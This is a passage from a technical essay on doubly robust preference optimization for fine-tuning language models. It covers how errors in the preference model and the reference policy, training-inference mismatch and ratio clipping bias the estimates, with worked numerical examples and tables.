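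*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025), which shares several authors with the DRPO article, adds a variance-reduction step to existing algorithms. When the reward or preference model is misspecified, adding this step to an algorithm lowers the variance and mean squared error of the estimated parameters and brings the trained policy closer to the best one. These improvements don't imply that the remaining error goes to zero.

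A doubly robust estimate can also help to judge a policy without training it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this for systems that write N responses and show the user only the one with the highest score. Its estimator allows the two recorded responses to come from different policies and the opponent to be a policy other than the reference. Each residual therefore needs a ratio for the whole pair:

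(probability of the pair under the policies to be compared) / (probability of the pair under the policies that wrote the data).

The ratio and the residual take the responses in the same order, so the estimate is unbiased when the ratio is correct, even if the preference model favors the first response.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a developer has many labels from an AI judge but only a few from people. Its method, DB-DPO, still relies on Bradley–Terry. It computes the DPO loss with the judge's labels, then uses the human-labeled pairs to measure how much the loss changes when human labels replace the judge's, and corrects for the difference. Because the two sets of responses may come from different models, DB-DPO weights each human-labeled pair by the product of two importance ratios,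 so two ratios of 10 give a weight of 100.

Their other method, DIPO, drops Bradley–Terry and estimates total preference, as DRPO does, with the judge as ĝ. The analysis of both methods assumes that the human and AI datasets have the same distribution of prompts, and that the developer either knows which policy wrote the human-labeled responses or estimates it on separate data. DIPO's correction formula also assumes that swapping the two responses exactly reverses the judge's verdict, so it needs the same symmetry condition as equation 8 unless the developer randomizes the order of the responses given to the judge. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate is efficient for a fixed policy, under conditions that include the judge's accuracy, but they do not claim this for the trained policy.

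Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, avoid estimating the weights. They train image generators on a large set of image pairs. An AI model labels every pair, and people label a small part of the set. The counterpart of the propensity score is the chance that a pair received a human label. If the developer picks the pairs for human labeling at random, this chance is known exactly, and the corrected loss is unbiased however poor the AI labels are.

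The correction replaces the label of each human-labeled pair with

AI label + (human label − AI label) / (share of pairs with human labels).

If people labeled a quarter of the pairs, each difference between a person's label and the AI model's prediction is multiplied by four. When the model gives an image a 0.8 chance of winning and the person chooses the other image, the training target becomes 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4. This is not a probability, but the targets have the right average across the dataset. Pham and colleagues also prove a bound for when the developer must estimate the labeling probabilities, and it contains the familiar product of two errors. With random labeling, one of those errors is zero.

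This guarantee is stronger than DRPO's but narrower. It requires an AI labeler that did not learn from the same human labels, and it corrects only the labels. The method still minimizes the DPO loss, so it depends on Bradley–Terry and on the reference policy, as DPO does. Random labeling also can't show how people would judge images that the new policy would produce but the dataset lacks. DRPO is meant to address this problem for text, and its weights depend on the reference policy's probability of generating each response, which a developer often has to estimate.

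## Is the preference model or the reference policy ever exactly right?

The preference model is almost certainly not exactly right, because it has to predict people's choices. The reference policy can be exactly right if the developer generated the responses and recorded the probability of each one. One correct model is enough to remove the bias that comes from the product of the two models' errors, so whether that bias remains depends largely on where the responses came from.

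### How human choices depart from Bradley–Terry

Annotators often disagree. For *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three people gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random labeling would have produced full agreement 6% of the time. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs when judging overall quality, but fully agreed 87% of the time when judging harmlessness. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of almost 80% on 300 pairs and a range of 60% to 75% elsewhere.

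A preference model can be correct even when people disagree, because the function g* is a probability. If a pair splits people evenly, its g* is ½. Problems arise when one model is used to describe people with different tastes.

Suppose two equally large groups of people each follow Bradley–Terry exactly. In one group, A's reward is 3 higher than B's, and B's equals C's. In the other, A's equals B's, and B's is 3 higher than C's. Across both groups, people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches these two figures predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%.

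Mixed tastes can also produce cycles. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle in the majority's preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. One version of the result assumes that each labeler ranks the responses uniformly at random. The cycles then occur because there are few labelers. In a very large population of such labelers, every response would win half of its comparisons, and Bradley–Terry would fit perfectly.

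Measured cycles are less common than that theorem might suggest. *TASTE* (2026) reports a cycle rate of 6% for HPSv2, a collection of human rankings of AI-generated images. Five raters who ranked four images at random would produce a cycle about 21% of the time. People may be more or less consistent about text than about images.

Finding no cycles would not show that Bradley–Terry holds either. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, studies a condition that Bradley–Terry implies: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Failing to reject this condition is not evidence that it holds, so Toyoda developed a test that can provide such evidence. The simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair, whereas a preference dataset often has a single label per pair. Even a successful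 test would not establish Bradley–Terry, because the two-group example above satisfies the condition but violates Bradley–Terry.

Labels also contain mistakes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* cites two studies of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues in which methods that allow for flipped labels worked best when they assumed a flip rate of 10%. This evidence is indirect, because the studies tuned the rate rather than counting flipped labels. But if 10% of labels do flip at random, even the best response can't win more than 90% of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model can't represent that ceiling.

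Replacing people with AI judges reduces the noise but doesn't make the preference model correct. In the *TaP* sample, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Yet *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices were more intransitive than sampling noise could explain, for every combination of model and dataset tested. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, showed that AI judges of long answers are vulnerable to adversarial changes that don't alter an answer's meaning.

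*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs' numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for an item. The difference between two stated prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function, which assigns one number to each option as a reward model does, could faithfully summarize the models' answers.

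### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Reward models' scores differ widely on recent benchmarks. The figures below are percentages from Wang and colleagues' comparison. The second column of scores comes from the part of the PPE benchmark that tests agreement with human preferences.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preferences | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
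| GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 82.6 |

The best models do much better than this on some tests. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench results in which a Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 96.0% overall and 93.5% on the hard items. The older reward models in the same comparison scored 42% to 63% on those items.

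The product bias in the doubly robust estimate depends on the error in the preference model's predicted probabilities, while benchmarks mostly measure whether the model ranks the better response first. If 70% of people prefer A and the model predicts 95%, it ranks the pair correctly but its probability is off by 0.25.

A low score on human preferences can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues put agreement between annotators on HH at about 63%. Two people agree on a pair with probability g*² + (1 − g*)², so if this averages 0.63, even a perfect preference model could match at most about 75% of individual labels. A score of 70% on data like these could therefore come from quite a good model. The benchmarks show that reward models have improved, but they don't measure the size of ĝ − g*.

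### Why a more general model can still be wrong

A developer can replace Bradley–Terry with a general preference model, which describes each response with several numbers instead of one score and can therefore represent cyclic preferences. Xu and colleagues point out that such a model still has to be correctly specified. Even if it can represent the true preference function, training may not find that function, because the labels are limited and noisy. The direct method also applies the model to the new policy's responses, which may be quite unlike those that people compared.

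Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model predicts a whole distribution of ratings for each response and assumes no particular shape for it. On human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, the predicted distributions were 0.80 points away from the human ones on average, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. On correctness, the baseline was slightly closer by two of the three measures. Part of the remaining distance is sampling noise, because each response had only a handful of human ratings, but the diffusion model clearly did not recover the human distribution exactly.

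*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. DRPO does not need this distribution to estimate total preference, which depends only on the average choice for each pair, and pairwise labels can in principle identify that average. The distribution does matter if the developer wants to weight groups of annotators differently, or if the policy will serve people whose mix of tastes differs from the annotators'.

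### When the developer sampled the responses and logged their probabilities

What a developer knows about the reference policy depends on how they got the responses. They may have generated the responses and logged their probabilities, they may have taken the responses from another model or a mixture of models, or they may have only the text and fine-tune a model to imitate it.

A developer who logged the probabilities knows them, just as a statistical office does when it draws households by lottery. If each household had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, a weight of 50 is correct however badly the office predicts incomes. Kang and Schafer's problem was harder because people decided for themselves whether to respond, so the analyst had to estimate each person's probability of responding.

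In the formula for DRPO's bias, the preference model's error is multiplied by

1 − π_ref(y) / π̂_ref(y).

With the reference policy's true probabilities, this factor is zero for every response, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the preference model predicts. Because the reference policy is correct, the two models cannot both be misspecified. A bad preference model still makes the estimate noisier, and large importance ratios can make it very noisy, but collecting more comparisons reduces the noise.

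This result requires the usual conditions: the developer fits ĝ on separate data, handles the order of the two responses correctly, and has some chance of sampling every response that π might generate. It also holds only for the estimator without clipping. If clipping reduces a true importance ratio from 10 to 2.5, the correction removes only a quarter of the preference model's error for that response.

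The logged probabilities must also match how often responses end up in the dataset. Developers often raise or lower the sampling temperature, which changes how strongly the model favors its likelier tokens, and the log should contain the probabilities after that change. Some samplers never choose the least likely tokens, and reweighting can't make up for the responses this excludes. Filtering can also make the logged probabilities wrong. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, but the developer discards half of the A's before labeling. A now makes up a third of the responses, while the log still gives it a probability of one half.

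### The gap between sampling and training

A developer who saved the responses but not their probabilities can recompute the probabilities by running the same model again, but the numbers will be slightly different. Developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine and train with separate software, and the two programs round and order their arithmetic differently even with identical weights.

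*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap between the training and sampling programs as the difference between the log-probabilities they give a token. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average difference was small in every batch, but the difference for some tokens was nearly 1.0, which means one program gave such a token almost 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

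To find out whether this gap matters, the researchers built a sampling engine that reproduces the training software's numbers exactly. They then compared two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether the sampling and training numbers matched. With ordinary sampling, the reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while the run with matching numbers kept improving and reached 0.534.

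How closely the two programs agree depends largely on the type of model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the probabilities that the two programs gave each sampled token. In a dense model, the probabilities nearly always matched closely. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. After reinforcement learning, the ratio of the two probabilities in such a model averaged 7.07 and its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens on which the programs disagreed enormously dominate these averages.

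That figure overstates the effect on probabilities, because the odds of a near-certain token can change a lot while its probability hardly changes. After Yu and colleagues accounted for this, the average square was 22.9, which is still large enough to make an exact correction very noisy.

These experiments concern reinforcement learning on math problems, but the same gap should appear whenever someone recomputes probabilities for a preference dataset, where the errors accumulate over a whole response. If the recomputed log-probabilities are off by 0.01 per token, independently and in random directions, the total over 1,000 tokens is typically off by about 0.3, and the importance ratio by about a third.

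*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies, including recording which subnetworks the model used during sampling and using the same ones in training, and making the inference engine and training software agree bit for bit. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends a number format that rounds more finely. For a fixed preference dataset, it is easier to save each probability when sampling the response. The inference engine generated the text, so its probabilities define π_ref, and the training software's are only an estimate.

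### Variance-reduced preference optimization

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* introduces variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which assumes that the developer knows the reference policy π_ref or has a model very close to it. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) uses the same name for a different method, designed for diffusion language models.

VRPO keeps an existing method such as DPO, with its simple Bradley–Terry model, and adds a more flexible preference model ĝ. Let ℓ(y₁, y₂, z) be the ordinary loss for a pair with label z, and let u be an artificial label drawn from ĝ. For each prompt, VRPO replaces the ordinary loss with

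ℓ(y₁, y₂, z) − E[ ℓ(y₁, y₂, u) ] + E[ ℓ(y₁*, y₂*, u) ],

where y₁* and y₂* are new responses drawn from the reference policy. The second term relabels the recorded pair with ĝ, and the third does the same for new pairs. If the reference policy is correct, the two terms have the same average and cancel, however wrong ĝ is. If ĝ is also accurate, subtracting the second term removes much of the accidental variation in which pairs the dataset happens to contain. The third term adds little noise, because the developer can generate as many new pairs as the computing budget allows.

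The main theorem guarantees that the fitted parameters have lower variance when the simple model is misspecified, but only in large samples and only if ĝ approaches g* as the data grow. If ĝ stays wrong, it still adds no bias, but lower variance is no longer guaranteed, because the term for ĝ's error shrinks at the same rate as the improvement. When the simple model is correct, the variance does not improve in large samples.

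With or without VRPO, training converges to the best Bradley–Terry fit, so if Bradley–Terry is wrong, the resulting policy keeps that error. DRPO with known probabilities has a stronger guarantee in that case because it estimates total preference directly.

VRPO is also doubly robust, but only when the simple model is correct. If ĝ is right and the reference policy is wrong, the first two terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on pairs from the wrong distribution. The wrong distribution generally changes the best parameters if the simple model is misspecified, but not if the model is correct and the pairs cover enough cases.

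On HH, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to those of competing methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the method and the sampling temperature. The gains were smaller on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference policy was known to be wrong. The HH experiment is classified as having a correct reference policy, but that policy was reconstructed by fine-tuning on the dataset.

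### When the responses came from other models

Public datasets often combine text from many sources. In each TaP comparison, two different language models wrote the two responses. The long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* come partly from systems compared in Chatbot Arena and partly from people on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and nobody can log the probability that a person would write a particular answer.

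Suppose two models each wrote half of the responses, and the developer uses only the first as π̂_ref. The first model contributes half of the mixture, so its probability for a response can be at most twice the true one, but it can be too small by any factor. If the first model gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the second gives it 10⁻³⁰, the true probability is about 5 × 10⁻³¹, and the importance ratio is five billion times too large.

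A developer who has both models and knows what share of the responses each one generated can calculate the mixture's probabilities exactly. But if each pair always contains one response from each model, the two responses are not independent draws from one policy, so the estimator needs a ratio for the whole pair.

### When the developer rebuilds the policy by fine-tuning

If the original model is unavailable, Xu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the responses in the dataset, as they did for HH. For TL;DR, they used a public model that its developers had trained on a filtered part of the data, and they describe this model as misspecified.

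No one can calculate the error in either case, since that would require the missing probabilities. A small error per token still implies a large error per response. If the KL divergence from π_ref to π̂_ref is 0.01 per token, it adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, so the reconstruction typically gives a new response from the reference policy a probability about 7 times too low.

KL divergence is never negative, so the average error in π̂_ref's log probabilities is always an underestimate, which is the more dangerous direction. The responses used for fine-tuning are an exception, because a model that has partly memorized them gives them too much probability, which makes their ratios too small. Fitting π̂_ref on one part of the data and applying it to another avoids the memorization but not the underestimates.

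### Are both models likely to be wrong about the same responses?

No study discussed here measures the correlation between the two models' errors, so what follows is an inference. The closest evidence is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), in which Christian, Thompson and colleagues had reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma words about love and relationships.

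The difference appeared even when Christian and colleagues trained both kinds of model on identical data with identical settings, so at least one of the two must have been wrong about the annotators' preferences. In their experiments, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference substantially. Other researchers trained a pair of models on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the base model, and those models still differed noticeably.

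The underlying language models showed the same leanings in the probabilities they gave those words, both before and after instruction tuning. If a developer fine-tunes one base model into both ĝ and π̂_ref, both may inherit its leanings. A Llama-based pair might overrate answers about freedom and overestimate how often the reference policy generated them.

Errors that match in this way would not cancel. Suppose half of π's responses are of a kind the base model favors. For these, ĝ is 0.1 too high and π̂_ref is twice the true probability, so the correction subtracts 0.05 instead of 0.1. For the other half, ĝ is 0.1 too low and π̂_ref is half the true probability, so the correction adds 0.2 instead of 0.1. The direct method's errors average to zero, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.075 too high.

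Fine-tuning may weaken the link between the two models' errors, because the preference model learns from labels and the reference policy from text. A developer could also weaken it by building them on different base models or using an outside judge as ĝ. But both models will still tend to be least accurate on kinds of responses that are rare in the data.

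## What is left of the guarantee when both models are slightly wrong?

If the reward model has a typical error of 0.1 and the estimated reference policy has a typical relative error of 0.05, the error term in DRPO's performance bound is their product, 0.005. The corresponding term is 0.1 for PPO and 0.05 for DPO. Halving both errors would halve the terms for PPO and DPO but cut DRPO's to a quarter. DRPO has this advantage even when neither model is correct, as long as both are close.

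A cleverer formula also seems unlikely to do fundamentally better. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) studies a related problem with two auxiliary models, where the analyst knows how large each model's error may be and little else about the truth. In that setting, no estimator's error can shrink faster than n^(−1/2) plus the product of the two models' errors. A faster rate is sometimes possible if the analyst also knows that the true functions are smooth.

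But comparing 0.005 with 0.1 omits the constants in the bounds and assumes that a reference-policy error of 0.05 is realistic. It also leaves out the search for a high-scoring policy and the clipping of importance ratios during training.

### How much the constants matter

The theorems leave out the cap on the importance ratio, which Xu and colleagues write as 1/ε in their appendix. There, the error terms are proportional to:

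- DRPO: (1/ε) × (reference-policy error) × (reward error)
- PPO: (1/√ε) × (reward error)

Dividing DRPO's term by PPO's shows that DRPO's is smaller only if the reference-policy error is below √ε. Xu and colleagues don't make this comparison, which ignores all other constants. If no importance ratio exceeds 100, the reference-policy error has to be below 0.1. If it is 0.05 and the other model's error is 0.1, DRPO's term is 0.5 and PPO's is 1, so DRPO's advantage shrinks from 20-fold to twofold.

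A cap of 100 is low for text. The middle column of the next table shows how much more likely π can make each token of a 128-token response, on average, before the whole response's ratio reaches the cap.

| Largest importance ratio | Average increase per token | DRPO's error term is smaller if the reference-policy error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 0.01 |

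The cap enters the two bounds differently because of how the proofs average the errors. Both proofs measure errors on responses from the reference policy, then bound how large those errors could be on responses from π. Importance ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so very large ones must be rare, and their average square can't exceed the cap. PPO's bound uses only the square root of that average, so the cap enters as its square root. In DRPO's bias, two errors are multiplied inside the average, and both may be largest where the ratio is largest, so the proof has to allow for the full cap.

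An invented example comes close to both limits. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses and all of π's, so the true ratio is 100. For these answers, the preference model is 0.2 too high and π̂_ref is half the true probability. Both models are almost exactly right about everything else. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the errors are only about 0.03 for the preference model and 0.05 for the reference policy, and their product is 0.0014. But the direct method's estimate for π is 0.2 too high. The correction should subtract 0.2 but subtracts 0.4, which leaves the doubly robust estimate 0.2 too low. This bias is about 140 times the product of the two average errors.

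A developer can measure both errors on the dataset, find them small, and still have a badly biased estimate. The bias depends on how wrong the models are about the responses that π generates, and a preference dataset may contain few of those.

The cap also affects the terms that shrink with more data. DRPO's proof multiplies √(v/n) by at least 1/ε, while PPO's proof has no such factor. With a cap of 100, DRPO would need at least 10,000 times as many records to shrink this term to the same size. PPO also needs comparisons to train its reward model, but the bound includes this in the reward error. DRPO's bound on expected reward contains a further constant because the proof converts a gap in total preference into a gap in reward by dividing by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. That slope is 0.25 where two responses have equal rewards but only 0.018 where their rewards differ by 4.

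These are upper bounds, so the constants don't show that PPO is better. But they do rule out the simplest argument for DRPO, that a product of two small numbers must be smaller than either one.

### From errors per token to errors per response

The reference-policy error in the theorems concerns whole responses, so small errors per token compound with length.

Suppose π̂_ref's error in the log-probability of each token is independent of the others and roughly normal, with standard deviation s. Over T tokens the total error has variance s²T. Because π_ref and π̂_ref both sum to 1 over all responses, the ratio π̂_ref/π_ref must average exactly 1 over responses from the reference policy. Its average square is then exp(s²T), and the relative error in the theorems is

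‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ = √( exp(s²T) − 1 ).

| Error per token, s | 20 tokens | 128 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 148 |

The middle column matches the limit of 128 tokens that Xu and colleagues set for summaries. At that length, a relative error of 0.05 for the whole response requires s to be about 0.004, so each token's probability must be accurate to within about 0.4%. A model that is typically 5% off per token would be excellent by most standards, but its relative error for the whole response is 0.61. The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that this error is bounded so that it can drop some higher-order terms, which is harmless when the error is 0.1 but not when it is 148.

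Squaring a figure in the table gives it a more direct meaning. Suppose the reference-policy errors are unrelated to the preference model's errors and to which responses π favors. The importance ratios are then too large by an average factor of exp(s²T), and the doubly robust bias is

−( exp(s²T) − 1 ) × (bias of the direct method).

With s = 0.05 and 128 tokens, the correction replaces the direct method's bias with one 38% as large in the opposite direction. With s = 0.1 and the same length, the new bias is 2.6 times as large as the old one. The two biases are equal in size when the relative error is 1, which happens at s = 0.074 for 128 tokens and at s = 0.026 for 1,000. Rescaling the ratios to average 1 would remove this bias, but equation 8 doesn't rescale them.

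In practice, s is smallest when a developer recomputes the original model's probabilities with different software. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, reports the average gap between the log-probabilities that the sampling and training programs gave to tokens from a 4-billion-parameter model. The gap was 0.0122 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and 0.0016 in FP16, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* recommends. FP16 has finer spacing between numbers, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001, compared with 1.008 in BF16.

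If these gaps follow a normal distribution, they correspond to values of s of about 0.015 in BF16 and 0.002 in FP16. The relative error is then 0.17 in BF16 and 0.02 in FP16 for a 128-token response, and 0.51 and 0.06 for 1,000 tokens. With a cap of 100 on the importance ratio, the FP16 errors would meet the requirement of 0.1 at both lengths, and the BF16 errors would miss it at both. Double robustness would still help at an error of 0.17, because unrelated errors of that size would leave only about 3% (0.17 squared) of the direct method's bias.

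A developer who has to rebuild the reference policy by fine-tuning is in a much worse position. Under the same assumptions, a KL divergence of 0.01 per token corresponds to an s of 0.14 and a relative error of 3.5 for 128 tokens. The doubly robust bias would be about 12 times the direct method's.

Real errors also include larger outliers than a normal distribution would predict. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes training runs in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and about 0.01 in the training program, while the average difference for other tokens in the same response was around 0.001. One such token makes the probability of the whole response wrong by a factor of about 40, even if the probabilities of the other tokens are accurate.

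Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the normal assumption with measured ratios. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle while the program that wrote the responses kept the original weights, so the two policies drifted apart. They tracked the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples as informative as the unequally weighted ones. Under the normal assumption, it should have fallen below half the batch at step 14, but it did so at step 11, when training with importance sampling also began to go wrong. These ratios were for single tokens. For whole responses, *VESPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the ratio grows exponentially with length, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) that a few responses can come to dominate an update.

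Large errors over a whole response don't always ruin training. When Li and colleagues used a low-precision sampling program, the error in log-probability was about 0.02 per token and added up to 8.9 on long responses, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. Yet a correction applied one token at a time let a smaller model they trained on such samples do as well on test problems as one trained without the mismatch. This correction never multiplies the errors together, but DRPO's formula does, because a person judges the whole response and the ratio has to cover all of it.

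### Searching for the policy with the highest estimate

So far π has been fixed, but training compares many policies and tends to find those whose estimates are too high. This problem also arises in ordinary preference optimization. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) surveys remedies for it there and notes that removing the separate reward model, as DPO does, still leaves a limited stand-in for human preferences.

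Searching for the best policy doesn't necessarily undo double robustness either. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) bounds the loss from choosing treatments to maximize doubly robust scores. But that result requires the auxiliary models to converge to the truth fast enough. A small example shows what can go wrong when their errors persist.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The win rates below are against the reference policy, and the last column shows the limit of the doubly robust estimate for a policy that always gives that row's response.

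| Response | True reference probability | Estimated reference probability | True win rate | Predicted win rate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The preference model is never off by more than 0.03, and it ranks the responses correctly, so a developer who used the direct method would choose A, the best response. The doubly robust estimate for A is exactly right, because π̂_ref is correct there. For B, the correction should add 0.03. But π̂_ref assigns B a fifth of its true probability, so the correction adds 0.15 and raises the estimate from 0.47 to 0.62. A developer who maximized this estimate would choose B and lose 0.10 in total preference.

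These models look good by the theorems' measures. The preference error is about 0.03 and the reference-policy error about 0.19, so their product is 0.006, close to the 0.005 of the favorable case. But the loss is 16 times larger because B is rare. An error on 5% of the reference policy's responses adds little to either average, but it affects every response of a policy that always answers B.

The KL penalty helps here. It makes the best policy proportional to π̂_ref(y) · exp(estimate/β), so B's low estimated probability also counts against it. With β at 0.08, the effective value in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the best policy would give B only 2% of the time. But this protection has a limit, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the error while the correction grows in proportion to it:

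| Estimated reference probability of B (true value 0.05) | Doubly robust estimate for B | Share of B in the best penalized policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 2% |
| 0.005 | 0.77 | 7% |
| 0.002 | 1.22 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1.97 | Nearly 100% |

The guarantee also requires β to approach zero as the data grow, which would remove the protection. In the first row, a β below about 0.005 makes B the most common response.

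The direct method can also pick the wrong response when both models are wrong. Suppose the preference model overrates B, predicting a win rate of 0.65, and π̂_ref gives B a probability of 0.03. The direct method now picks B. The doubly robust correction should subtract 0.15 but subtracts 0.25, giving an estimate of 0.40. This estimate is too low, but it still leaves A in first place, so the doubly robust method picks the right response.

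The two methods therefore tend to go wrong on different responses. The direct method leads training toward responses the preference model overrates. The doubly robust estimate can also be too high for these responses if π̂_ref overestimates their probability, but never by more than the preference model's own error. For responses the preference model underrates, the doubly robust estimate can be too high by any amount if π̂_ref underestimates their probability severely enough. A developer who looked only for overrated responses, the usual sign of trouble in PPO, would miss these errors.

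Noise in the labels creates a similar opportunity, even when both models are exactly right. When people would choose either response in a record half the time and the first happened to win, the record's residual is +0.5. If π makes that response 100 times likelier than the reference policy did, and hardly changes the other, the correction for this record is almost 25. A policy that did the same for every winner in the dataset would have an estimated total preference of about 25, even though total preference is a probability and can't exceed 1. A long response's probability might rise only from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁸, so π would still almost never generate it. The KL penalty would barely change, since it averages over responses that π generates.

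The theorem covers this kind of overfitting through its complexity terms and the cap on the ratio. The cap is essential because without it, a flexible language model could raise the estimate almost without limit while behaving much as before.

Some direct evidence suggests that training can exploit very small errors in probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* includes a run on math problems that used the sampling program's own recorded probabilities in its ratios. The reward still fell to about 0.4, while it stayed around 0.93 in a run where the sampling and training programs matched exactly. The paper's explanation is that the updates exploited rounding artifacts in the training program and so did not improve what the sampling program wrote. In a check on the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities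 moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when the programs matched. The experiment used a different algorithm and no human preferences, so it doesn't show how often DRPO would fail in this way.

### What clipping gives up and what it protects

DRPO's training procedure clips each response's importance ratio, most likely to between 0.04 and 2.5. Even with a correct reference policy, replacing a true ratio w with w′ leaves a bias for that response of

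(preference model's error) × (1 − w′/w).

When a response is 100 times as likely under π as under the reference policy, clipping the ratio at 2.5 leaves 97.5% of the error. For responses that are much more likely under π, the method is therefore close to the direct method, and its accuracy depends mainly on the preference model.

Xu and colleagues call the range "fairly casual (and wide)", but it is narrow for a whole response, even though it would be wide for a single token. A 128-token response reaches the upper limit once π makes its tokens 0.7% more likely on average, and the lower limit once π makes them about 2.5% less likely. For summaries, they start training from the estimated reference policy, where every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The correction therefore starts at full strength and weakens as the policy changes.

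Clipping can stop training short of the best policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, D and E, and the developer knows that the reference policy writes D 1% of the time. People prefer D to E 70% of the time, but the preference model predicts 45%. Without clipping or a penalty, the correct reference policy compensates for the preference model's error, and training moves toward always answering D. With clipping, D's share rises at first because the correction outweighs the preference model's prediction. Once D's share passes 2.5%, the ratio of that share to the reference policy's 1% is at the clipping limit and the correction stops growing, while the direct term favors E more strongly as D becomes more common. The correction and the direct term balance when π answers D about 13% of the time. More data would not change that, so the guarantee for a correct reference policy no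 longer holds.

The same mechanism limits the damage in the example with three responses. Without a penalty, the unclipped method ends up always answering B. With clipping, a policy that starts from π̂_ref increases B's share from 1% to about 3% and then stops, because the inflated correction can't grow further. The policy answers A the rest of the time, which is nearly optimal.

More generally, limiting each ratio to 2.5 means the correction can shift an estimate by at most 2.5 times the preference model's average absolute error on the dataset. If that error is 0.1, the shift can't exceed 0.25, however wrong π̂_ref is. Clipped DRPO therefore can't fail the way the standard formula did in Kang and Schafer's simulation. Wherever the true ratio is at least 1.25, the weight is at most twice what it should be, so the correction can't make the preference model's error larger.

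Clipping also reduces noise, which is the main reason to use it. Suppose the reference policy is known exactly, but π's log-probabilities differ from it by about 0.2 per token. Under the normal assumption, 100,000 comparisons of 128-token responses would have an effective sample size of only about 600. An unbiased estimate with that much noise may well be less useful than a slightly biased one. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for token ratios, in which a cap replaces a potentially enormous variance term with a bounded one but adds a bias that depends on how much the cap cuts off.

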